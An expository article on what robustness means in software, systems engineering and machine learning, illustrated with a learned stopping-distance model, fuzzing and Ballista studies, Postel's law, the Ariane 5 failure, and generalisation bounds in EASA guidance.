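# Robustness in software, systems and machine learning: invalid inputs and the training range

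## Inputs, specifications and learned models

Robustness is, roughly, the ability of a program, machine or statistical model to keep working properly when its inputs or surroundings vary. Software engineers, systems engineers and machine-learning researchers use the word for different properties, and a product can have one and lack another. The difference matters in practice when a product contains machine learning, in which a program's behaviour is fitted to examples instead of written by hand.

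A car might have a component that uses its speed to predict how far the car will travel before it stops. An engineer has fitted the component's learned model to recorded braking runs at speeds between 5 and 30 metres per second (18 to 108 km/h). If the speed sensor fails, the component may receive no value at all. It may also receive 17.3 m/s, an ordinary speed that is missing from the recorded runs. On a test track, it may receive 60 m/s (216 km/h) when the car really is travelling at that speed, which is twice the speed of the fastest recorded run.

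"Robust" means something different in each of these cases. When a value is missing, the component has nothing to predict from, so being robust means detecting the gap and responding in an orderly way, for instance by reporting a fault. At 17.3 m/s, it means predicting accurately at a speed that is not in the runs but is close to many that are. A reading of 60 m/s is as valid as any other, but the runs provide no evidence about such speeds, so it is unclear why anyone should believe the prediction.

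Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, observe that the meaning of "robustness" changes with context and research community, and that the word is missing from the indexes of three highly influential machine-learning textbooks. They recommend naming both what is supposed to stay stable and what varies. Doing so separates the cases above, because losing a sensor reading, moving to a nearby speed and doubling the top speed are three different changes.

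### The stopping-distance example

Physics supplies the right answer for this component. A car of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². Once the brakes are fully on, friction between tyres and road removes that energy, doing work μmgd over a distance d. Here μ is the coefficient of friction, a number for how well the tyres grip, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting the two quantities equal and cancelling the mass gives

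d = v² / (2μg)

With μ = 0.7, a common baseline for a dry road, and g = 9.81 m/s², the car needs 1.8 m to stop from 5 m/s, 21.8 m from 17.3 m/s and 65.5 m from 30 m/s. These figures leave out the driver's reaction time.

The learned model contains none of this physics. The engineer fitted it to pairs of speed and distance, all from runs on a dry road. Speed is the model's only input, so it has no information about the road surface. The example is artificial, because an engineer who knew the formula would not need the model. But the formula gives the true distance at every speed, including speeds that nobody drove, so the model's error is easy to calculate.

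### Writing a program and fitting a model

A programmer who writes the component by hand works from a specification, which states which inputs the program must handle and what it must do with each. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar definition from an aviation standard, where a specification is a collection of requirements that together define the functions and attributes of a system or part of one. The specification for the stopping-distance component might require it to accept any speed from 0 to 70 m/s, return v²/(2μg) to the nearest tenth of a metre, and report a fault for any other input. A speed of 60 m/s would then be valid, while a missing value, a word in place of a number and a speed of −4 m/s would all be invalid.

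The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* gives the example of a function that returns the date of the following day. Its specification limits months to 1–12 and days to 1–31, names the Gregorian calendar, and requires an error for inputs that are not valid dates. The input 30 February satisfies both numerical limits but is still invalid. Anyone can use this specification to decide whether a given output is right. A customer who wanted the Hebrew calendar would have no use for the function, but the program would still be correct because the fault is in the choice of specification. Verification checks a program against its specification, and validation checks it against what the customer needs.

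Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) compare a tax program with a system that captions photographs in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*. Nobody would accept a tax program that produced correct returns for only 98% of users, because a wrong return for even one valid input is a bug. The captioning system once produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it. People can see that this caption is poor, but there is no general rule for what makes a caption correct, and human judges may disagree. Developers turned to machine learning for captioning because they had no specification to program from.

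The contrast is less clear-cut than it looks, as Kästner and colleagues concede. Working programmers almost never have the formal specifications found in computer-science textbooks. Most specifications are informal documentation, many cover only part of the behaviour, and some exist only as an unwritten understanding. With ordinary software, people can still write the specification down when a dispute arises and use it to decide which part is at fault, but nobody knows how to do that for captions.

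Unlike a classical program, whose behaviour is determined by instructions, a learned model gets its behaviour from data. The engineer chooses a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, such as a family of curves relating speed to distance. A training procedure computes the distances that the current curve gives for the recorded speeds, compares them with the recorded distances, adjusts the parameters to reduce the mismatch, and repeats. *Machine Learning in Production* describes the difference between classical programs and learned models as one between deductive and inductive reasoning. Deduction derives a particular distance from the formula, and the result is correct if the formula is right. Induction infers a curve from particular distances, and a strong pattern in the data suggests a rule but does not guarantee that it holds generally.

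Researchers disagree about whether training examples can count as a specification. Delseny and colleagues use the word "pedestrian" to show how hard it is to specify a function in words. A dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing it with "person" includes them but is vaguer, and each further definition uses terms that also need defining. They argue that data may sometimes be the only way to state the intended function, so engineers must treat the dataset as part of the specification and require it to be just as correct and complete. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a study of the car-safety standard ISO 26262, argues that a training set is "not an adequate substitute for a specification". One reason is that a model may learn incidental details of the training set instead of what holds for all inputs in use.

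The two positions are closer than they seem, because a dataset can be part of a specification but can't replace it. The braking runs give the correct output at the speeds they contain, but they don't define which other speeds the component must handle, how accurate its outputs must be, or what it should do with a missing value. Someone has to decide those things separately, which is easy to forget when the component is learned.

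### Model, component and system

The model is only the fitted function from speed to distance. The software component is that function plus the ordinary code around it, which reads the sensor, checks the reading, converts units and passes on the result. The system is the whole car, including its brakes, other software and dashboard. The driver and the road are part of the system's environment.

Distinguishing these is useful because a weakness in the model is not necessarily a weakness in the car. A few lines of hand-written code can catch a missing value before it reaches the model. *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives Geoff Hulten's example of a smart toaster that uses a learned model to choose toasting times. Even a highly accurate model may one day choose a time long enough to start a fire. The designer can cap the time in ordinary code, add a temperature sensor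 that stops the heating, or fit a thermal fuse, a cheap part that cuts the power when it overheats. These measures prevent a fire without changing the model, although the toaster may still burn some toast.

Improving one component can also make the whole system worse. The captioning system that Kästner and colleagues discuss chains together an object detector, a sentence generator and a ranking model. For a picture of a toy bear at a keyboard, it produced the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When researchers replaced the detector's output with a perfect list of the objects present, the system described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, although there was no person. A sentence about a bear in glasses was presumably too improbable for the sentence generator. Anyone claiming robustness therefore needs to state whether they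 mean the model, the component or the system, since evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

### Data, distributions and the i.i.d. assumption

Machine learning describes inputs with terms from statistics. The input space is the set of all values that the model could receive, which for the stopping-distance model is every possible speed. A probability distribution describes how often different values occur. In supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer, the distribution covers pairs, here a speed and a stopping distance. The training distribution is the one that the training examples are assumed to come from. The deployment distribution is the one that applies when the model is in use.

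A loss function turns each error into a number. For a model that predicts quantities, a common choice is the squared error, (prediction − truth)². If the model predicts 63.5 m at 30 m/s, where the truth is 65.5 m, the loss is 4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over the training data small. The designer chooses the loss, and squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A prediction of 67.5 m would also have a loss of 4, although a driver who trusts the shorter figure may hit something, while one who trusts the longer figure only brakes early. Delseny and colleagues raise the same problem in pedestrian detection, where the usual loss functions do not distinguish a missed pedestrian, which can kill someone, from a false alarm, which causes needless braking.

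Engineers normally divide their examples into three parts. They fit the parameters to the training data. They use the validation data to choose between candidate models, such as a simpler curve and a more flexible one (this is unrelated to validation in the sense of checking what a customer needs). They hold back the test data until the end, to estimate how accurate the chosen model will be on new examples. As Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, an engineer who picks a model and estimates its accuracy with the same data will tend to overestimate the accuracy. Strictly, a test set can be used only once, and each braking run held back for it leaves one fewer to learn from.

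Even an untouched test set supports a conclusion about future inputs only if those inputs resemble it in the right way. Engineers usually assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example, past and future, is drawn independently from the same distribution. Fifty runs by one car on one afternoon are hard to treat as independent, since they share a set of tyres and a stretch of tarmac. For a product in use, identical distribution is the harder condition to meet, because it covers everything the model will encounter after the engineers have finished with it. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter on deep learning, calls i.i.d. the default assumption and gives the example of a cat door whose maker trains a cat detector on pictures of cats and dogs, installs it in a customer's house, and never updates it.

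Distribution shift occurs when the training and deployment distributions differ. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of mainly older men. Samples from healthy men were hard to get, so the company collected them from university students. A model could have separated the students from the patients almost perfectly, but the two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and physical activity, and real patients were unlikely to differ from healthy people in all those ways. Good results on the company's own samples would have been very weak evidence of how the test would perform in the clinic.

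A distribution shift is a change in the distribution as a whole, and it can happen without any unusual inputs. If the car with the stopping-distance component moves to a city centre and rarely exceeds 10 m/s, the deployment distribution has changed, though every speed may still lie between 5 and 30 m/s. The run at 60 m/s, by contrast, is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one that is very improbable or impossible under the training distribution. The relationship between speed and stopping distance can also shift. In winter, the car may drive at exactly the same speeds as in the training data, but its stopping distance at each speed is much longer on ice, and the change can't be detected from the speed reading alone.

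## Robustness of software and of whole systems

Software engineers mostly take their definition of robustness from IEEE 610.12, a glossary that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers issued in 1990. It defines robustness as the degree to which a component or a whole system continues to "function correctly" when it receives invalid inputs or its environment puts it under stress. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the joint international vocabulary for systems and software engineering, uses the same wording.

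Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, concludes that since the definition concerns a degree, one can strictly answer only how robust a system is, not whether it is robust. He also thinks that stressful conditions apply to computers and hardly to programs. Heat or damp can stop a computer, but the instructions for adding 2 and 3 give 5 at any room temperature. Only the part of the definition about invalid inputs would then apply to software.

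The distinction between invalid inputs and stressful conditions seems right for temperature but less convincing for memory. A running program asks the operating system for memory, and on a busy machine the system may refuse. Miller, Koski and colleagues simulated such a shortage in 1995 and crashed almost half of the programs they tested, because those programs did not check whether they had received the memory. The refusal could be called either an invalid input or a stressful condition, and the choice makes little difference.

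### Correct behaviour on an excluded input

The word "correctly" causes more trouble, since it means agreeing with the specification, and the specification excludes invalid inputs. Put a speed of −4 m/s into the formula for stopping distance and the result is 1.2 m, because squaring removes the minus sign. As a distance, that figure is neither right nor wrong, since the specification promises no distance for a negative speed. But the specification does demand a fault report for any speed outside 0 to 70 m/s, so a component that returned 1.2 m would be incorrect all the same. (Another specification might let −4 m/s stand for reversing, and then 1.2 m would be the right answer.)

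A program can behave correctly on an invalid input if its specification defines what it should do. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, sort inputs into those that should work, those that should produce an error, and those for which the specification defines no behaviour. In the undefined cases, a tester has no correct response to compare with and can only check that the program doesn't crash or hang.

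The documented response may be to reject the input with a message for a person, return an error code that other software can test for, or fall back on a safe default. Whether a default is safe depends on how the component is used. Suppose the component assumed 70 m/s, the highest speed allowed, whenever the sensor failed. It would report a stopping distance of 357 m. This errs on the cautious side if the car only shows a warning light when the gap ahead is too short, but it could cause an emergency stop in ordinary traffic if the car brakes automatically.

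DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires developers to fill gaps in the requirements they are given by writing derived requirements. Delseny and colleagues describe these as covering behaviour that can't be traced to the original requirements. For example, a customer who orders a stopping-distance display probably won't mention broken wires, so the developers would add their own requirement, such as blanking the display within half a second of losing the signal. Reviewers then look for the mechanism that does this in the design and code, and testers try to make it fail.

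Delseny and colleagues give the DO-178C definition of robustness as correct operation despite "abnormal inputs and conditions", whereas Ladkin quotes it with "invalid inputs". The first wording is wider because it includes inputs that are abnormal but valid, such as a speed of 60 m/s for most cars.

Researchers had also studied writing these requirements less than any other part of the work, according to *A Systematic Review of Software Robustness* (Shahrokni and Feldt, 2012). The review selected 144 relevant papers from 9,193 search results. Most proposed designs or testing methods, typically working with operating systems and off-the-shelf components, and few examined how to determine what robust behaviour a product needs.

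### Checking an input step by step

The usual way to achieve this kind of robustness is input validation, in which ordinary code checks whether to pass a reading to the model. Suppose the sensor should deliver ten readings a second.

The code first checks that a reading has arrived. It then checks the reading's type, or kind of data, because the model needs a number and can't use text such as "ERR". Some programming languages do much of this checking automatically. In Ada, which is common in safety-critical work, a programmer can declare a numeric type with a stated range, and the program raises an exception (a signal that interrupts normal execution) when a value falls outside that range.

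Someone must then choose the limits, here 0 and 70 m/s, and that choice determines which inputs are invalid. Ladkin gives the example of a hospital database that could accept body temperatures from 35 to 38 °C or from 33 to 40 °C. A reading of 34 °C is invalid only under the first rule. Both rules would reject a reading of 30 °C from a living patient with hypothermia, so a limit meant to catch typing errors can also reject a correct reading that doctors badly need.

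A second weakness of range checks is that they accept false values that fall within the range. Ladkin distinguishes such mistaken input from invalid input. If a nurse measures 38 °C but types 36, no range check will catch the error. In the car, a faulty sensor might report 17.3 m/s when the true speed is 27.3 m/s. The component would then predict 21.8 m for a car that needs 54.3 m to stop.

Catching that requires a consistency check against other information, such as the speed from a satellite receiver or the previous reading. On a dry road with μ = 0.7, friction can slow the car by at most about 6.9 m/s every second, or 0.7 m/s in the tenth of a second between readings. A drop from 25 to 5 m/s between two readings therefore can't be ordinary braking.

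| Speed sensor | Satellite receiver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No reading | 17.1 m/s | Fault: missing value |
| "ERR" | 17.1 m/s | Fault: wrong type |
| −4 m/s | 4.1 m/s | Fault: outside the limits |
| 17.3 m/s | 27.3 m/s | Fault: sensors disagree |
| 17.3 m/s | 17.1 m/s | Passes |
| 60 m/s | 59.8 m/s | Passes |

The last row is the test-track run, which the checks correctly accept. The checks contain no information about the speeds in the braking runs.

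### Testing with bad inputs

Nobody can try every input, so testers divide inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and try one or two from each. For the speed reading, the classes might be missing values, text, numbers below 0, numbers from 0 to 70, and numbers above 70. Mistakes are common at the boundaries, where a programmer may have written "less than" instead of "at most", so testers also try −0.1, 0, 70 and 70.1. Kropp and colleagues report that in some mature test suites, tests with invalid conditions outnumber ordinary ones by four or five to one.

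This method only covers the classes that somebody thought of. Fuzzing, which feeds a program random data, depends less on the tester's imagination. It began during a storm, when one of three researchers at the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a telephone line. Rain on the line kept inserting stray characters into the commands, and these characters, surprisingly, crashed basic programs.

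Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, wrote a program called fuzz to generate random characters and fed its output to 88 utilities, including text editors, mail programs and compilers, on several versions of UNIX. The twelve kinds of input stream were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters long, and some included control characters or the zero character as well as printable characters. A program failed if it crashed or ran endlessly. Between 24% and 33% of the utilities failed on each fully tested system. IBM's AIX, a commercially tested product, had the lowest failure rate, with 12 failures among 49 utilities, but the researchers still judged it as susceptible as the others.

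A common cause of failure was copying input into a fixed block of memory without checking that it would fit. Input that was too long overwrote the memory after the block, which is also how the Internet worm of 1988 broke into computers. Other failures arose in the code meant to handle errors. The unit-conversion program caught arithmetic errors, counted them and then returned to the faulty step, which failed again, so the program never finished. The C shell, which reads users' commands, crashed on the input "!o%8f". It found no such command, so it put the text into an error message, and the printing routine took "%8f" as an instruction to print a number it had not been given.

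Programmers had known about the memory problem for years. In a message that McVoy (2022) quotes, the UNIX pioneer Douglas McIlroy recalls that Dennis Ritchie once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the main directory. Many crashed, but nobody felt moved to fix them. The excuse was that "no real-life input looks like that". By the 1995 follow-up, every system the researchers could compare had improved, though all still had significant failure rates.

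Random characters are poorly suited to testing functions that expect more structured input, such as an open file and a length. Kropp and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a system called Ballista to test such functions. They used it on 233 functions from POSIX, a standard that defines how programs ask an operating system for services. They listed ordinary and awkward values for 20 types of data, rather than writing separate tests for each function, and Ballista tried combinations of these values. The values for a whole number included 0, 1, −1 and the largest the machine can hold. Those for a file included one open for reading, one open for writing and one that had been deleted. The function that reads from a file takes three arguments with 13, 15 and 16 test values, which makes 3,120 tests.

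Across ten operating systems, each tested between about 55,000 and 93,000 times, the average failure rate per function ranged from 9.99% for AIX to 22.69% for QNX. At most 58% of a system's functions had no failures. On three systems, a single function could crash the whole machine.

These rates give the share of tests designed to provoke failures that led to a crash or hang, so QNX did not fail on every fifth call in normal use. Kropp and colleagues also warn that a function can pass every test and still be wrong, because Ballista could not detect when a call accepted invalid input and reported success. In principle, an operating system that silently accepted bad inputs would score better than one that stopped. Two functions that jump to a given memory address failed every test, but the POSIX standard does not require them to recover from a bad address. The researchers thought most of the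 other failing calls could plausibly have returned an error code.

The method also worked on other systems. Koopman and DeVale (2000) extended the tests to 15 systems in *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*. Shelton, Koopman and Devale (2000) ran more than two million tests on six versions of Windows in *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*. Engineers have since tried similar tests on autonomous-vehicle software.

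Ballista is a form of fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause a fault and watch what happens. Bad arguments are only one sort of fault, and an engineer testing the stopping-distance component could also unplug the speed sensor mid-run, freeze its output at 17.3 m/s, or delay each reading by a second. The delayed readings would all be numbers between 0 and 70, so only a check on timing or against the second sensor would reveal the delay.

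### Being liberal in what you accept

Everything so far has treated rejection as a good response, but the early Internet had a different tradition. Its engineers were connecting machines that ran software by many authors, and Jon Postel, who edited the first specifications, expected people to interpret them differently. His advice, now known as the robustness principle or Postel's law, was to be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. A program should follow the rules strictly in its own messages but tolerate mistakes in other programs' messages where it can.

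Many engineers credit the principle with much of the Internet's success. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, an Internet Architecture Board document, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) accept the parts about surviving software defects and hostile messages, but they object to tolerating messages that the specification never provided for. If existing programs accept a faulty message, the programmer who caused the fault never learns of it. The faulty program spreads, and anyone who writes a new program must make it tolerate the same mistake, until the mistake is in effect part of the standard.

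One example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A browser's opening message to a server can list optional extensions in any order. Some widely used servers cut the connection if the last extension in the list was empty, although the message was valid. Browser makers couldn't repair other people's servers, so they had to put a non-empty extension last.

The stopping-distance component shows how tolerance can hide a fault. Suppose a new sensor reports speed in km/h by mistake, and a liberal programmer has made the component treat any number above 70 as km/h and divide it by 3.6. The component would correctly convert a reading of 108 to 30 m/s. But it would take a reading of 50 as 50 m/s and predict a stopping distance of 182 m, when the car is doing 13.9 m/s and needs only 14 m. A strict component would also get the 50 wrong, but it would report a fault on the first fast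 drive, and someone would find out about the sensor.

Thomson and Schinazi therefore recommend reporting errors clearly to the people who can fix the problem and regularly repairing the specification itself. The history of BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes, suggests that strictness can go too far. Its specification required a router to reset the whole connection when it received an invalid update. Many operators ignored this and had their routers treat only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later specification adopted that practice with precise rules. Thomson and Schinazi also limit their advice to software that people can update, and the board's approval was broad but not unanimous.

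### When the thing that must keep working is a system

In systems engineering, robustness need not involve invalid inputs. *Robustness (glossary)* (2025), in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), lists the IEEE definition third. The first two definitions are a system's inherent strength to withstand external demands without losing function, and its ability to resist losing capability under adverse conditions. A steep, wet road is an adverse condition for a car, but not an invalid input. The ISO and European Union definitions for AI systems are closer to this sense.

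The same event can show that the software is robust and the whole system is not. When the speed sensor fails and the component reports a fault, the software has done what its specification requires. But the driver no longer gets a stopping distance, so the system has lost a function. To be robust in the SEBoK sense, the car needs another source for the speed, or at least brakes that work without the component. Engineers often settle for a middle ground called graceful degradation, in which the system loses part of its function and keeps the rest.

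Robustness overlaps with neighbouring terms, and the literature does not use them consistently. The international electrotechnical vocabulary, as quoted by Ladkin, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required for a given time under given conditions. A car that runs for ten years in a mild climate is reliable there. Whether it starts at −40 °C is a question about robustness, unless the maker listed that temperature among the given conditions, which would make it a question about reliability.

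Fault tolerance means continuing to work when a part has failed. *OS Resilience* (Planeta and Döbel, 2023) lists it alongside preventing, removing and forecasting faults as ways to make a system dependable. The failure may have a cause inside the system, such as a worn bearing, whereas robustness in the SEBoK sense concerns demands from outside.

Resilience has the least settled meaning of these words. Delseny and colleagues quote a distinction in which a robust system endures stress unchanged and a resilient one adapts to it. By that definition, a concrete sea wall is robust, and a salt marsh that floods and recovers is resilient. SEBoK instead treats robustness as a basic attribute of resilience. The practical difference is whether the system may temporarily stop working, and a requirement can specify this directly as the longest acceptable interruption.

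Confusing these meanings has done harm. The British Post Office used a transaction system called Horizon and prosecuted people who ran local branches when their accounts did not add up. At the 2010 trial of one of them, Seema Misra, the prosecution called Horizon a robust system and argued that she would have noticed any computer problem. She was convicted and sent to prison. In a civil case in 2019, the judge found that Horizon had shown transactions that never took place. Ladkin points out that counsel for the Post Office in that case defined robustness as working well in the overwhelming majority of cases, with controls to limit the damage in the others. That is mainly a claim about reliability. Invalid input was not among the disputed issues, and software that rejects all invalid input could still show transactions that never took place.

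### Redundancy

A system can be more robust than its parts. If a car has three speed sensors and its software uses the middle reading, the software still gets a usable speed when a stone knocks one sensor off its wheel. The smart toaster's thermal fuse was a cruder example, and engineers put monitors around other learned models to make the whole system more robust than the model.

The benefit is large if the sensors fail independently. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a trip, and the car loses its speed reading when at least two fail. With p for the chance that one sensor fails, the chance of losing the reading is

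3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million. Now suppose that one sensor failure in twenty has a cause that disables all three, such as a break in a shared power supply. That alone happens on 1 trip in 20,000, which is 50 in a million, and the neat calculation above is out by a factor of more than 15. Ladkin makes the same point about Horizon-like systems. If a transaction and its recovery procedure both need one database, losing the database defeats both, and nobody may simply multiply their chances of failure.

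Conversely, robust components can form a fragile system. Suppose the stopping-distance component returns −1 to signal a fault, as documented, and passes every robustness test. The dashboard's programmer, who has not read the documentation, drops the minus sign because distances are never negative. When the sensor fails on a motorway, the driver sees a stopping distance of 1 m.

### Ariane 5

Something very similar destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

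Part of the software aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose once an Ariane 5 had left the ground. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had needed that in case of a late hold in the countdown. It calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a signed 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence the horizontal bias exceeded that limit.

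The conversion raised an exception. The specification required the processor to signal the failure, store the details and shut down after any exception. The back-up unit shut down first. The active unit shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later and sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which interpreted it as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow and broke up.

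Whether the velocity in the Ariane 5 accident was an invalid input depends on which part of the system is considered. It was invalid for the conversion instruction but normal for the rocket, which was on its proper course and really moving at that velocity. For the inertial unit, the question has no clear answer, because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of its specification. As a result, nobody had defined how the unit should behave at that velocity, although every planned flight was going to produce it. Kropp and colleagues fairly cite the accident as a robustness problem in reused software, but a tester working from the unit's specification would have had no reason to try the values that caused the failure.

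The engineers had looked for conversions that might fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that these three values had physical limits or a large margin of safety, which was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4. A formal proof that the conversion could never fail would presumably have assumed the same range, so even a valid proof would not have helped on the new rocket.

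The redundancy did not help because it was designed for random hardware faults. If a chip burns out in one unit, the other is probably healthy, so it makes sense to shut down the broken one. But a design error is present in both units. The Inquiry Board considered that the exception was detected properly but handled badly, and that the supplier had only followed its specification in making the units shut down, even though their hardware was working.

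The board recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best available data. This appears to contradict Thomson and Schinazi's advice to fail clearly on anything unexpected, but the two apply to different situations. After a refused Internet connection, a programmer can read the error message and repair the software before trying again, but nobody can do that in the seconds after a rocket loses its guidance. In this case an inaccurate alignment figure would have done no harm, because nothing in flight depended on it.

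The board concluded that engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding the unit simulated signals for the planned trajectory. But the supplier's specification contained no trajectory to test against, and simulations of the complete flight used software in place of the two units, following a 1992 decision that the real ones already counted as qualified. The board recommended, among other things, putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, and searching all flight software for unstated assumptions about the values it would handle. Such a search is feasible in a hand-written program, where the limit of 32,767 follows from a particular line of code. The fitted curve in the stopping-distance model has no line that marks 30 m/s as the highest speed in the braking runs, and it raises no exception at 60 m/s.

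## Robustness of a learned model as generalisation within its training range

No specification gives the correct stopping distance for each speed, so the engineer can judge the learned model only against recorded runs. One definition of robustness for learned models is therefore based on the training data.

By this definition, a model is robust if its expected error is small on new inputs from its training range. This property can be called in-range generalisation. The training range is the region of input space compatible with the training distribution, where the examples can support an answer. For the stopping-distance model, the range is roughly 5 to 30 m/s. A robust model would predict well at 17.3 m/s, but its prediction at 60 m/s would not affect whether it is robust. The edge of the range is harder to find when a model has many inputs.

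The main argument for the definition is that it requires a model to work well only on inputs that its evidence covers. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, gives the example of two programmers computing the sine function. One writes code that works well between −π and π, then uses the fact that the sine repeats to extend it to larger numbers. The other trains a model on inputs between −4π and 4π and cannot guarantee its answers outside that interval. The model's accuracy further out would need separate evidence, even if someone looking at the examples might guess that the pattern continues.

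Delseny and colleagues reach a similar view from aircraft certification. DO-178C demands written derived requirements, which work for a foreseeable fault such as a broken wire. They work badly for pedestrian detection, because nobody can list all the ways a street may look different. A person can adapt to an unforeseen situation, but a model has only what it learned in training. Delseny and colleagues conclude that a model's robustness should concern how inputs vary relative to the training data.

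The variations they mean include sensor noise, failing sensors and malicious changes, as well as genuine inputs that differ slightly from the training examples. In-range generalisation covers the genuine inputs, and covers noise only if the training data contained noise of the same kind, so it is narrower than their notion of robustness. Other authors use separate words for the two ideas. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA memorandum by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), lists both generalisability and robustness as properties that need evidence, and many researchers reserve "robustness" for performance under change.

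### Expected error, empirical error and the gap

To measure in-range generalisation, the engineer needs a rule for what counts as an error. Suppose a prediction is wrong if it misses the true distance by more than a metre, so that each prediction has a loss of 0 or 1. The empirical error is the average loss on the data in hand, here the share of recorded runs that the model gets wrong. The expected error is the average loss over all the runs that the training distribution could produce, with each weighted by its probability. For a model f and n examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ),

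empirical error = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

expected error = E[L(f(x), y)]

generalisation gap = expected error − empirical error

where L is the loss and E stands for the average over the distribution. The engineer can calculate the empirical error. Nobody can calculate the expected error, because that would require knowing the distribution exactly.

Empirical and expected error can differ greatly. A model could store the recorded runs and answer 0 m at every other speed. Its empirical error would be zero, but if speeds rarely repeat exactly, its expected error would be close to 100%. A model that answered 30 m at every speed would have a small gap between the two errors, but both would be large. If the speeds were spread evenly over the range, it would be wrong on about 97% of runs, whether recorded or new. Robustness in this sense requires both a small empirical error and a small gap.

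Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains how a fixed model can have a probability of failure. A model that has stopped learning always returns the same answer to the same input, so only the choice of input is random. The failure probability is the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong, and it therefore depends on the distribution of inputs. If the stopping-distance model is wrong only above 28 m/s, it fails often on a motorway and never in a city centre.

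How far the empirical error may understate the expected error depends partly on how many curves the engineer chose from. Suppose first that someone had picked a single curve before seeing any data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the chance that its error on n runs falls short of its expected error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). If training instead picks from N candidate curves, the chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by that much is at most N times as large. Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives

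gap ≤ √[ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

With a million candidates, 100,000 runs and δ = 0.01, the result is about 0.01, so the expected error would exceed the empirical error by no more than one percentage point. Having many candidates adds little to this margin because only the logarithm of their number enters the formula. But a family of curves with adjustable parameters normally contains infinitely many candidates, so the theory replaces their number with a measure of the family's flexibility, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes.

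### The bound in EASA's guidance

Regulators have taken an interest in such results. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sets an objective called LM-04, which is that an applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The general form is

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate, and δ is the accepted risk that the statement is false. The probability is over training sets. With δ = 0.01, at least 99% of training sets of that size would produce a model whose gap is below ε. An applicant who collected one of the others would get no warning. The remaining 1% is not the model's error rate, which depends on the empirical error and ε.

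EASA gives an example based on the VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced to measure the flexibility of a family of models. It is the largest number of inputs for which some model in the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, if a warning light comes on above a speed set by training, the family of possible settings has a VC dimension of 1. For a single reading, one setting turns the light on and another leaves it off, but for two different readings, no setting turns it on at the lower speed and off at the higher. A family with a high VC dimension can fit almost any pattern in the training data, including patterns that arose by chance.

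For a family with VC dimension d and n training examples, the bound is

gap < √[ (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

With d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the ratio 2n/d is 200, whose natural logarithm is about 5.3, so the first term is about 5,298. The second term is 4.6 for δ = 0.01. Dividing the sum by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.23. A model that got 2% of its training examples wrong could therefore have an expected error of up to 25%, and this limit would fall slowly with more data.

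| VC dimension | Training examples | Bound on the gap, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 124 million | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.83 |

Requiring greater confidence raises the bound comparatively little. Reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bound in the first row only from 0.2303 to 0.2305.

In the last row, where the VC dimension equals the number of examples, the bound is close to √(ln 2) and would be nearly the same if both were a thousand. This bound is almost worthless, since no error rate can exceed 1. Researchers call a bound vacuous when it rules out nothing that matters. Bounds for large neural networks are commonly vacuous, because worst-case VC bounds grow at least as fast as the number of parameters. Delseny and colleagues put the VC dimension of a tiny network, with ten inputs and two layers of twelve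 units, at 301, its number of parameters. For a network with a VC dimension of 100,000, they calculate that a gap of 0.00001 would require around 10¹⁵ examples.

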